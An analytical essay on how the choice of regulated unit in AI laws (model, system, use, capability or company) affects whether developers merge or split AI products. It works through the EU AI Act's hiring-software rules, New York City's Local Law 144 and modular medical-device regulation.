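# How the unit that AI rules regulate affects the way AI systems are built

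## Units of regulation and ways of building AI systems

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that make or use it to test it, document it, register it or report accidents. Each law must specify what these duties apply to, called the unit of regulation, and every unit within the law's scope carries its own set of duties. Legislators have so far chosen five kinds of unit, ranging from a single trained model to a whole company. Developers choose how to build and package a product, so they partly decide how many units it contains. A law can therefore give them a reason to build one large general model or a chain of smaller parts, regardless of which works better.

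### Five things a law can count

The smallest unit is the AI model, which consists of the parameters that training produced and the architecture that arranges them (laws differ on what else belongs to it). One example is the language model that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. People almost always use a model as part of an AI system, which combines one or more models with the interface, tools, filters and other software that make them usable. A bank's chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a model with a login page, access to account data and a filter against abusive replies.

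A law can also attach duties to a use or a release. If a landlord asks a chatbot to write a birthday speech and then to choose between two tenants, a rule about uses could cover only the choice of tenant. Under a rule about releases, the duties of a photo app's developer begin when the app enters an app store, not while staff are testing it in the office.

The unit of regulation can be a capability, meaning something the software can do regardless of its intended use. A program that can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recording has that capability even if its maker sells it for audiobooks. The unit can also be the company, in which case a firm with twenty employees might be exempt from paperwork that a multinational has to file for an identical app.

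### One product, built two ways

A software platform for schools might have ten functions. Six are routine: translating letters to parents, transcribing lessons, drafting worksheets, planning timetables, summarising staff meetings and answering homework questions. The other four affect a pupil's prospects: ranking applicants for admission, marking essays, recommending course levels and watching for cheating during tests.

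In a monolithic design, one general model performs most or all of this work. The publisher writes different instructions for each function, but essays, letters and recordings all pass through the same parameters. Improving the model improves every function at once, and may also change functions the publisher meant to leave alone.

A modular design divides the work among separate parts. A speech model transcribes, a small model trained on marked essays marks new ones, an ordinary scheduling program plans the timetable, and software called a router sends each request to the right part. The publisher can replace the essay marker without changing the scheduling program, but someone has to maintain the connections, and a mistake in the transcript carries over into the meeting summary. Many real products fall in between. A general model does most of the reasoning, and the software around it, known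 as scaffolding, gives it tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps.

How a company packages its AI products for legal purposes is a separate choice from how it engineers them. It could sell ten apps, each a separate system, that all send their requests to one general model, or it could sell a chain of six models as a single system. A rule that counts systems therefore directly affects how a company packages its products, and only indirectly affects how many models they contain. The reverse is true of a rule that counts models.

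### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses more than one of these units. It regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it. Among systems, the strictest ordinary duties fall on those that are high-risk because of their purpose. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed use, as all four of the sensitive school functions do, or if it has a safety role in a regulated product such as a machine. The relevant purpose is largely the one given by the provider, the company offering the system under its name. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, ties a "safety function" to the intended purpose "as determined by the provider". *The AI Act and Technological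 Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recounts that the framework originally centred on systems, and that lawmakers added a parallel regime for models when ChatGPT and similar systems appeared during the negotiations. This regime covers any model capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, with extra duties for the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computation used in training. A provider that builds its own general-purpose model into a product has both sets of duties, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

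### What a cost per unit rewards

Suppose a product has k functions, of which r are regulated. Each regulated unit costs a fixed amount F, for things like setting up a risk file and registering the unit, plus an amount c to test and document each function inside it.

A developer has k functions, r of which are regulated, and compliance costs F for each regulated unit plus c for each function in it. If the developer merges all the functions into one unit, the regulated functions bring the whole unit under the law, and compliance costs F + kc. If the developer sells each function as a separate unit, only the regulated ones incur compliance costs, which total r(F + c). Merging is cheaper when r exceeds (F + kc) / (F + c).

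With illustrative values of k = 10, F = €30,000 and c = €10,000, the merged product costs €130,000 to bring into compliance, however many of its functions are regulated. Each separate regulated unit costs €40,000, so three cost €120,000 and four cost €160,000. The school platform, with four regulated functions, is therefore €30,000 cheaper as one unit. If the legislature took test supervision off its list, the platform would be €10,000 cheaper as separate units.

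| Regulated functions (r) | All ten merged | Every function separate | Regulated functions together, the rest outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €130,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| 2 | €130,000 | €80,000 | €50,000 |
| 3 | €130,000 | €120,000 | €60,000 |
| 4 | €130,000 | €160,000 | €70,000 |
| 10 | €130,000 | €400,000 | €130,000 |

The last column shows a design that puts the regulated functions into one unit and keeps everything else out. It costs F + rc, which is never more than merging or splitting costs, so a publisher free to choose any design would prefer it. The publisher has to choose between merging and splitting only if something rules this design out. For example, customers may want to buy the essay marker without the admissions tool, or the law may treat closely connected parts as one system. The EU has a rule on this question for split architectures.

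The break-even point also changes considerably with the fixed cost, F. If F rises to €100,000, merging is cheaper from two regulated functions onwards. If it falls to €5,000, splitting stays cheaper up to six, with a tie at seven. Whether a law that counts systems favours big or small units therefore depends on how much of the cost is fixed.

### Official estimates of the cost

The best-known official estimate of compliance costs, €29,277 a year, does not measure F in this example, though it looks similar. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) calculated it for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by adding the costs of five requirements: €2,763 for training data, €4,390 for documents and record-keeping, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy.

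That sum is the cost per "AI unit", which in the study means €170,000 worth of AI system. A system that cost €340,000 to develop counts as two units and incurs the cost twice. The cost is therefore proportional to a system's value, with no fixed part.

The cost table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* uses a different base. It puts the one-off cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 "per application", plus €3,000 to €7,500 per application for verifying compliance and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurrent costs. The one-off amount is consistent with the study's numbers if human oversight and robustness testing are excluded. The other three requirements cost €10,780 in total, and Renda and colleagues estimated that about 36 percent of the cost would disappear by 2025 because companies would learn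 and already do part of the work anyway. That leaves about €6,900.

Taken literally, the two ways of stating the cost favour opposite designs. Suppose the school platform is worth €170,000 and its ten functions are equally valuable. If cost is proportional to value, splitting is cheaper, because the merged platform costs €29,277 a year and the four regulated functions on their own cost €11,711. If every application costs the same flat amount, whatever it contains, one merged application is cheaper than two or more separate ones. Nobody had measured which assumption is more accurate. Renda and colleagues made the cost proportional to value so that they could scale it up to total investment in AI, and the Commission was describing an average application. Neither was trying to predict how developers would package their products.

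Renda and colleagues estimate that a new quality management system, the set of internal procedures by which a firm controls its development work, costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. This is the one large fixed cost in the study, and a firm can share most of it among its products. It therefore has little effect on the choice between merging and splitting within one company, but it is a reason not to divide the work among several companies that would each need their own system.

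Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included the cost of these procedures in his estimate. In a response that appears in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called that "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the supporting study, made a similar complaint about the study's headline result, an annual cost of 17 percent of a system's value. The full percentage applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements.

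These are all forecasts, and they have had little checking since they were made. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, still used the 2021 figures. It added 34 percent for the case in which no official technical standards are available, based on a survey in which about 40 percent of respondents gave no number. Actual costs will not be known for some time. According to the European Parliament Research Service, the duties for systems with listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

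Some of the Act's critics want a product's legal burden not to depend on its design. Meyers and colleagues argue that regulation should not favour one way of organising the supply of AI over another unless a higher goal, such as accountability, justifies it. In the arithmetic above, a scheme would meet that standard if each company paid F once and then c for every regulated function, whichever system contains it. Every design would then cost F + rc. Regulators would have to inspect functions instead of systems, which is hard in a monolithic product because its functions share the same parameters.

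### Size thresholds and aggregation rules

A size threshold works differently from a cost per unit because units below the threshold incur no compliance costs. The incentive to split a model is strongest just above the threshold. Suppose that a law applies to any model that cost more than €100 million to train, and that compliance costs €5 million. A developer planning a €120 million model could instead train two for €60 million each and divide the work between them. The law would cover neither model, so the developer would come out ahead if the extra engineering and the loss of quality cost less than €5 million. A developer planning a €900 million model would have to split it into at least nine parts, which would probably damage the product far more than compliance would.

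An aggregation rule removes the incentive to split a model. If the law adds up the cost of all the models that one developer trains for the same product, the two smaller models count as €120 million, and the duties apply under both plans. Splitting then saves the developer no money and still has its technical drawbacks.

Company-size thresholds can also give firms a reason to split up. The European Union's Omnibus extended some of the lighter treatment for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up, and took its definitions from existing Commission recommendations. Under those definitions, a firm must include the staff and turnover of linked enterprises, so a large group cannot make its AI team count as a small business by moving it into a subsidiary.

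Even under an aggregation rule, a company can move work outside the rule's scope by giving it to an independent firm. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) found a similar gap in the Act as first proposed. If a contractor built a custom system for a client and did not sell it under its own name, the client counted as the provider instead of the contractor. They inferred that companies might sometimes prefer to sell development services instead of finished software, leaving the provider's duties with a client that "may not fully understand" the system.

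### Evidence that a rule changed a design

Engler and Renda inferred that incentive from the draft's definitions and did not report any company acting on it. They did mention that firms maintaining open-source software sometimes already work as contractors, selling support for programs that anyone can download for free. A count of AI contractors would therefore be weak evidence of the Act's effect, since a company may choose a design that suits a rule for other reasons.

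The clearest sign that a rule has affected how AI systems are built is a change at the rule's threshold. If a law sets a threshold of €100 million and models then cluster at €95 million, with a new gap just above the threshold, chance is a poor explanation. Products far from the threshold should show little change. If a rule depends on a product's purpose instead, the equivalent sign is that developers remove a function, or describe it differently in the instructions, exactly where the legal definition begins.

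A redesign that a company finished before anyone proposed the rule cannot be a response to it. A later date is weaker evidence that the redesign was a response, particularly in the EU. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the last of its high-risk duties apply in August 2028. Companies could be preparing for those duties at any point in these more than seven years, so almost any change to a European AI product in that time will look like a possible response to the Act.

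Changes in how AI systems are built often have good commercial explanations. Developers combine models because customers dislike choosing between them, and they split products because small models are cheaper to run. A company's statement that it changed a product to stay outside a rule would settle most doubts, but companies have little reason to make one. Comparing markets can provide some of the same evidence. If the publisher of a school platform removed the cheating detector from its European version in autumn 2027 but kept selling it in Canada, a general fall in demand for cheating detectors would not explain the difference.

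## Hiring software in the EU and New York City

Recruitment software is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, but its parts can differ greatly in how much they affect an applicant. A product might have four parts. A parser copies names, dates, degrees and job titles from each CV into a database. A duplicate detector finds people who have applied twice. A scoring model rates each applicant's fit with the job from 0 to 100. An agent, a program that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, opens the best-rated files, compares them with the job description and drafts a shortlist of ten.

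If the law classified each part of the product separately, only the scoring model and the agent would carry the full high-risk duties. The European Commission wants to classify the product as a whole. New York City's rule depends instead on how much weight an employer gives to the software's output, which makes it much easier for employers to avoid.

### The exemptions for minor tasks

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on recruitment covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates, and all four parts have something to do with that. Article 6(3) then lets a provider exempt a system that plays only a minor role. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

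- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The most detailed guide to these conditions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which the Commission published for comment on 19 May 2026. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider that meets one of them does not also have to prove that its system is harmless. But the Commission wants providers to interpret all four conditions in light of the general idea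 that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting how well each applicant would do a job is profiling, but sorting applicants by age or height may not be.

### Each part on its own

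The parser would qualify for an exemption. One of the Commission's examples is nearly the same product, a system that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. (The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the point of the article that covers preparatory tasks. Either ground would be enough for an exemption.) The parser would lose its exemption if it also interpreted the CVs, for instance by building competence profiles that affect who reaches the shortlist.

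The duplicate detector is an easier case, since a recital of the Act lists detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. If it only compares email addresses, it may not be an AI system, because the Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. How it handles the duplicates matters more. In an example about visa files, the Commission accepts a tool that marks exact duplicates as long as it does not filter out or hide documents. A detector that silently discarded an applicant's second, corrected CV would be harder to justify as a narrow procedural task.

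The scoring model meets none of the conditions. Scoring evaluates the applicant, so it is neither a narrow procedural task nor a preparatory one. There is no finished human work to improve and no past decision to check. The model also profiles applicants, which would rule out an exemption even if it met one of the conditions.

The Commission counts shortlisting and ranking as part of selection. An agent that picks ten people out of four hundred applicants does both, although a developer might argue that it only tidies up the scoring model's results. If the agent also reads the files and writes a reason for each choice, it evaluates candidates itself.

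| Part | Classification on its own | A change that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Exempt | Building profiles that affect shortlisting |
| Duplicate detector | Exempt | Hiding or discarding applications |
| Scoring model | High-risk | Removing the score |
| Shortlisting agent | High-risk | Limiting the agent to scheduling interviews |

In some of the Commission's other examples, a small difference separates an exempt tool from a high-risk one. A program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. It becomes high-risk if it generates the qualifications itself, or if it also compares CVs with the description and recommends people. A tool that looks up an applicant in the bar association's register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed" is exempt, but a background check that rates applicants as low, medium or high risk is not.

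In each of these cases, a developer could take the product out of the high-risk category by removing one function. The developer would be redesigning the product in response to the rule, but this would hardly be boundary gaming, because the product would actually do less to applicants.

### The product as a whole

It would be closer to boundary gaming if the developer replaced the scoring model with three smaller modules. The first would extract each applicant's years of experience and level of education, the second would record which of the job's requirements the applicant meets, and the third would sort the files by the number of requirements met. Together the modules would rank people, although each step resembles clerical work.

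The Commission says paragraph 75 of its draft is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk classification "by system design". When several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as a single system. If that system serves a use on the Annex III list, it is high-risk, and any exemptions its modules might have had on their own no longer apply. The Commission treats agents that work together through linked actions the same way. This is an aggregation rule, but it adds up influence on a decision rather than money or computation.

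The parser and the duplicate detector therefore become part of the same high-risk system as the scoring model and the agent. At the illustrative costs used earlier, €30,000 for each regulated unit and €10,000 for each function in it, the developer pays €70,000 for all four. The cheapest packaging, with only the two evaluative parts in a regulated unit, would cost €50,000, but it is no longer available.

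The rule has less effect on how the developer engineers the product. The product is high-risk whether the developer keeps building four separate parts or replaces them all with one large model. In this respect the draft comes close to the neutrality between designs that Meyers and colleagues ask for.

Under an exception in paragraph 76, a part that does strictly procedural or preparatory work can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. A scheduler that finds interview times after the recruiter has chosen the candidates should qualify. The parser does not qualify because the scoring model uses its output, and a misread date could lower an applicant's score. The duplicate detector also feeds the score if it merges two applications before scoring. If it only sends a note to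 the HR department and leaves the files unchanged, the developer has a reasonable case that it is exempt.

The same parser is exempt when a company buys it alone and its recruiters search the database themselves. Identical code can thus be inside a high-risk system at one customer and outside at another, because the classification depends on the configuration. (For medical software, EU guidance allows a manufacturer to treat some modules of a program separately.)

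Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm commentary, interprets the passage to mean that modular and agentic designs do not avoid the high-risk category. That is a fair reading of the Commission's intention, but the wording has some flaws. Neither paragraph gives an example, so a developer has to guess what "genuinely separable" means for two programs that share a database. Another passage, paragraph 90, goes further than paragraph 75 by denying the exemption to any system that is part of a complex interconnected one, such as an agentic system, without repeating the condition about influence on a decision. Read literally, paragraph 90 would make the interview scheduler high-risk as soon as an agent operated it. This is probably a drafting error, since the cross-reference in the same sentence leads to a paragraph on a different subject.

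Search tools are harder to classify. The Commission's draft exempts a CV database that recruiters can search, but it counts a sourcing tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria, such as years of experience, and the tool returns a shortlist of matching people. A vendor could remove the scoring model and the agent, keep the parser, and add a very good search function, and recruiters might still interview much the same applicants. Whether the product stayed exempt would presumably depend on whether the search function ranks its results or only retrieves them, but the draft does not settle this.

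### Human approval and the provider's own assessment

Many vendors would rather add human approval than remove a function. They could require a recruiter to approve every shortlist and then describe the software as a mere aid. Under paragraph 70, this does not affect whether the system falls within a listed use, because a recruiter's approval does not change what the system is for. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the vendor's excuse would be something it has to provide anyway. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a ranking tool whose users can review and override every recommendation. For a system that evaluates candidates, appreciable influence on the decision is enough, even if the software does not determine who gets the job.

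Under paragraph 71, human involvement has a smaller role, as evidence of what the software does. A recruiter might read all the applications, draw up the shortlist and write the reasons before a program flags contradictions between those reasons and the CVs. That program might qualify as improving finished human work, provided it does not produce a materially different list. A tool that audits past hiring decisions for bias can also be exempt if it uses anonymised data. If it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption. The exemption depends on the order of the work and who does the evaluating, which adding an approval button does not change.

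Providers make these judgements without asking an authority first. Before putting an exempt system on the market, the provider must write down the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the exemption it relies on and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

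Section 2.7.4 of the draft lists the safeguards against misuse of the exemptions. Market surveillance authorities can examine a provider's classification, order it to meet the high-risk requirements and demand corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape those requirements. But they can act only after a provider has classified its system, and they have to identify the system first. The register makes it easier to identify systems whose providers claim an exemption, but not systems whose providers decide that the system was never meant for a listed use.

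### A general assistant instead of a hiring product

A developer could avoid the question of parts by selling a general assistant rather than a recruitment product. The assistant might draft emails, summarise documents and answer questions. A recruiter could still paste in thirty CVs and ask for the best five. The assistant needs no separate parser or scoring model to do this, and its developer never designed it for hiring.

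Under paragraph 12 of the draft's general principles, the European Commission would decide whether the assistant is high-risk by looking at how the provider presents it in materials including instructions, contracts, terms of service, marketing and technical documents. If these present the assistant as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of its intended purpose. It considers this particularly likely where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider whose terms of service forbid hiring decisions therefore could not rely on that ban if its sales page shows the assistant ranking applicants.

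This makes it expensive to leave a product's purpose open. The assistant could count as high-risk for recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, and its provider would have to test and document it for each. Consistently excluding those uses costs very little, apart from the lost customers. A sensible provider would therefore rule out hiring in everything it publishes about the assistant and sell a separate recruitment edition with its own documentation. Both products can run on the same general-purpose model, so the rule gives the provider a reason to sell separate products but no reason to train several models or make its one model less general.

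Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes the assistant, and it does not require the provider to make the assistant refuse to rank CVs. A product could still work well for hiring even if every document about it advised against that use. If the provider profited from such use, that would be hard to reconcile with its stated exclusion of hiring, and an authority might well become suspicious, but the draft contains no technical test for this.

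A provider could also challenge the Commission's legal reasoning. Under the Act, reasonably foreseeable misuse lies outside the purpose that the provider specifies. In paragraph 12, the Commission blurs this distinction by using what is foreseeable to help establish the purpose. The Commission could reply that a company that advertises a product for every use has included all those uses in its specified purpose. That is convincing for an assistant sold as able to do any office job, but less so for one whose documents never mention hiring. The Commission itself does not treat capability alone as enough for regulation. In a footnote about public tenders and similar offers, it explains that software for comparing offers is not high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate one from a self-employed person.

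The classification also depends on who receives the output. A job seeker may use an assistant to rank vacancies or tailor a CV to a particular opening. The Commission places such tools outside the recruitment category because the candidate controls them and only the candidate sees the results. Use by an employer is high-risk, even though the model might compare the same CV with the same job advertisement.

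### When the customer becomes the provider

If the assistant's provider has clearly excluded hiring, the duties can pass to the customer. Article 25 makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A haulage firm that connects a general assistant to its job applications inbox, with standing instructions to score drivers, has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, even though it thought it was buying office software.

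The recruiter who pastes in thirty CVs one afternoon is a harder case, because it is unclear whether a single improvised request changes a system's intended purpose or is just misuse of the system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

The Omnibus rewrote part of the article. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine a company that does not cooperate. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. An exclusion in the documents therefore protects the vendor from both the high-risk classification and the duty to assist the haulage firm.

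Vendors have an obvious reason to write such exclusions, but the exclusions may raise the total cost of compliance. Renda and colleagues' lowest estimate for a new quality management system is €193,000. At that price, fifty employers that each turn an assistant into a hiring tool could spend €9.65 million in total, while a single vendor of recruitment software would pay once. The Omnibus reduces this cost by letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified system. But the duties still fall on a company that may know little about how the software works, like the contractors' clients in Engler and Renda's analysis.

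A different paragraph of Article 25 covers products that several companies build together. If one firm makes the parser and another combines it with a scoring model, the second firm is the provider of the high-risk system, and the two must agree in writing on what information and technical access the parser's maker will supply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This paragraph does not exempt suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use, so the haulage firm may be able to demand some help from the assistant's provider after all.

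### A draft with no legal force, and a later deadline

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, even in their final form. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Freshfields nevertheless expects the guidelines to influence market practice and supervisors. In June 2026, the firm said that another consultation of the AI Board, which brings together the member states, and another round of public comments were still to come. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by late November. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it was still working on related documents then, including a draft template that certain users of high-risk systems will need for assessing the effects on fundamental rights. The template is open for comments until 15 January 2027.

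The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the official technical standards were late. Only one of those standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

The new deadline also affects design, because a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider that has sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline can go on selling identical ones under the exemption. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A vendor can therefore postpone its duties by launching the four-part product in November 2027 and leaving it unchanged. Replacing the scoring model in 2028 would probably end the exemption, since scoring is the product's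 main function. It is less clear whether replacing only the parser would end it, because the Commission would regard the parser as part of the same system.

A burst of launches shortly before December 2027, followed by unusually few major updates, would suggest that the deadline had changed how companies build hiring software. That pattern would be evidence about the grace period but would reveal little about the split-architecture rule.

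### New York City's test

New York City began enforcing its own law on hiring software, Local Law 144 of 2021, on 5 July 2023. The duties fall on the employer or employment agency, not the vendor. Before using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen someone for a job in the city, the employer needs a bias audit less than a year old, in which an independent auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

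The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the implementing rule in 2023, and it narrowed that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
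- The employer uses the output to override conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The parser and the duplicate detector are unlikely to be covered on their own, since the law excludes databases and similar tools that do not support decisions. Whether the law covers the scoring model and the agent depends on how the employer uses them. If the model's score counts for 40 percent of the decision, and the interview and references for 30 percent each, the law applies. If all three count equally, it does not, because the score no longer outweighs the other criteria. If a recruiter interviews only the ten people on the agent's shortlist, the law probably applies, because the recruiter is relying on the shortlist alone at that stage. It probably does not apply if the recruiter reads all four hundred applications and treats the shortlist as a second opinion.

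An employer in New York City can therefore avoid the rule without changing the software, by changing a number in a spreadsheet or a sentence in the recruiters' instructions. Neither change would help the vendor in the EU, because the classification depends on the purpose for which it sells the system, and the system needs only appreciable influence on hiring decisions to be covered.

New York's rule also lacks a counterpart to paragraph 75. The employer could replace the single score with separate ones for skills, experience and personality, each worth 20 percent, and give the interview 40 percent. Software would then supply 60 percent of the decision, but no single score would outweigh the interview. The definition compares each output with the other criteria and does not add outputs together. A court might still apply the rule to such an arrangement, but the text alone does not seem to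 cover it.

### Missing notices

Few employers have posted an audit report or a notice. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for both at 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 percent) and notices from 13 (just over 3 percent).

Wright and colleagues did not conclude from those figures that disobedience was widespread. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether a tool is covered, and an employer that decides its tool is not covered has nothing to post. They coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which no one can tell from the absence of an audit alone whether an employer broke the law.

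Suppose that four employers have no audit and no notice on their websites, so a visitor to the sites can't tell which employers the law covers. A bakery chain has never bought hiring software. A bank used to give an automated score half the weight in its decisions, but cut that to a quarter in June 2023 so that the law would not apply. A hospital has changed nothing, and its lawyers concluded that the score was only one factor among many. A retailer rejects everyone who scores below 60 and ignores the law. Only the bank has redesigned its hiring process, and only the retailer is clearly in breach. Whether the hospital is in breach depends on whether its recruiters really use the score as its lawyers suppose.

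Missing notices are even weaker evidence than missing audits. Employers must publish a summary of an audit on their websites, but the implementing rule lets them notify candidates by mail or email. An employer with no notice online may therefore have sent one directly to candidates.

Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and lawyers in the United States often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may in fact select people from different groups at similar rates, but an employer with a poor result also has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, and it would then not publish the audit.

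A later audit by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), reviewed how the responsible city department enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also received only two complaints about hiring tools, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

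The Comptroller's findings make it more plausible that many notices are missing because employers simply did not comply. An employer that runs little risk of a fine has little reason to redesign its hiring process. The findings do not rule out redesign, however, because reducing the weight of a score takes almost no effort, and a cautious legal department might do it even if an inspection is unlikely. The gap between 1 and 17 also shows how much the count depends on who is checking. The auditors were right to use the word "potential", because they cannot tell from a website how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

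Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Vendors keep records of the settings their customers choose, and these might show that employers gave automated scores less weight just before July 2023. If the same employers left the settings unchanged for jobs in New Jersey, Local Law 144 would be the most likely reason for the change. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

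A vendor that relies on an exemption from the EU's rules will have to register its product and keep a written explanation. If a hiring tool changed from a ranking system into a "narrow procedural" one, researchers could compare that record with earlier versions of the tool. An employer in New York City that concludes the city's law doesn't cover its use of a tool does not have to tell anyone.

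## Medical software assessed module by module

Medical device law dealt with partly regulated products before the AI Act existed. A hospital's software may send invoices, book appointments and calculate radiation doses, and only the last of these is medical. Both the EU and the United States let a manufacturer put the medical part through review and leave the rest outside, as long as the rest does not interfere with it. (The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI start from the opposite presumption, that linked parts form one system.) Makers of medical software can therefore use the packaging that was cheapest for the school platform, with only the regulated functions in a regulated unit. They must provide evidence about the connections between the parts, and the cost of that evidence depends on how they build the product.

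### Who draws the boundary in the EU

The main EU guide is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), usually called MDCG 2019-11. The group represents the member states, and its guidance is not binding. Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. The harm a malfunction could cause does not matter at this stage. A staff-planning program is not a medical device, even if an error in it could leave a ward without a doctor.

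The 2025 revision expanded the chapter on modules. Under the working draft of May 2025, the manufacturer sets the boundary between the medical modules and the others. It must define where each module ends and how the modules connect, and tell users which ones carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

The manufacturer can't set the boundary between medical and non-medical modules just to save the most work. It has to show that the whole configuration is safe, including the connections, and that the other modules do not impair the medical ones. If a medical module needs a non-medical function to work, the manufacturer has to include that function in its assessment. In the draft's example, doctors operate a medical extension through the screen of an unregulated host program. The host stays unregulated, but the manufacturer must evaluate its interface along with the extension.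 Otherwise, the manufacturer might miss a layout that cuts off the last digit of a dose.

### How Rule 11 sets the risk class

Each medical module has its own risk class, which usually follows from Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, but it is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that only monitors the body is in class IIa, or in class IIb if changes in the vital signs it monitors could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I. For class IIa and above, an independent inspection organisation called a notified body has to assess the manufacturer's work.

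To help manufacturers apply the rule, the Medical Device Coordination Group provides a table that classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's information is. For a critical condition such as a stroke, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the next clinical step is in IIb, and software that only informs the doctor is in IIa.

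This gives manufacturers a reason to describe their products modestly. Cite Medical's *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11*, a consultancy's guide, compares two versions of an app. A version that only informs doctors of diagnostic options stays in class IIa even for the most serious diseases, while one intended for direct diagnosis may fall in class III.

Merging modules into one device can also raise the class of some of them. If several parts of the rules apply to one device, the strictest one determines its class. A manufacturer that sold a class IIa module and a class III module as a single device would have to meet class III requirements for both.

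### Functions under review in the United States

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, from regulating a non-medical software function as a device just because it is in the same product as a medical one. The FDA may still assess how the non-medical function affects the medical one. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains how it does this and extends the same approach to hardware.

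The regulated unit is the function, which the FDA defines as a distinct purpose of the product. A single program that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The FDA calls a function that it examines before sale the "function under review". The "other functions" include non-medical functions, medical functions exempt from review, and medical functions for which the agency has chosen not to enforce its rules.

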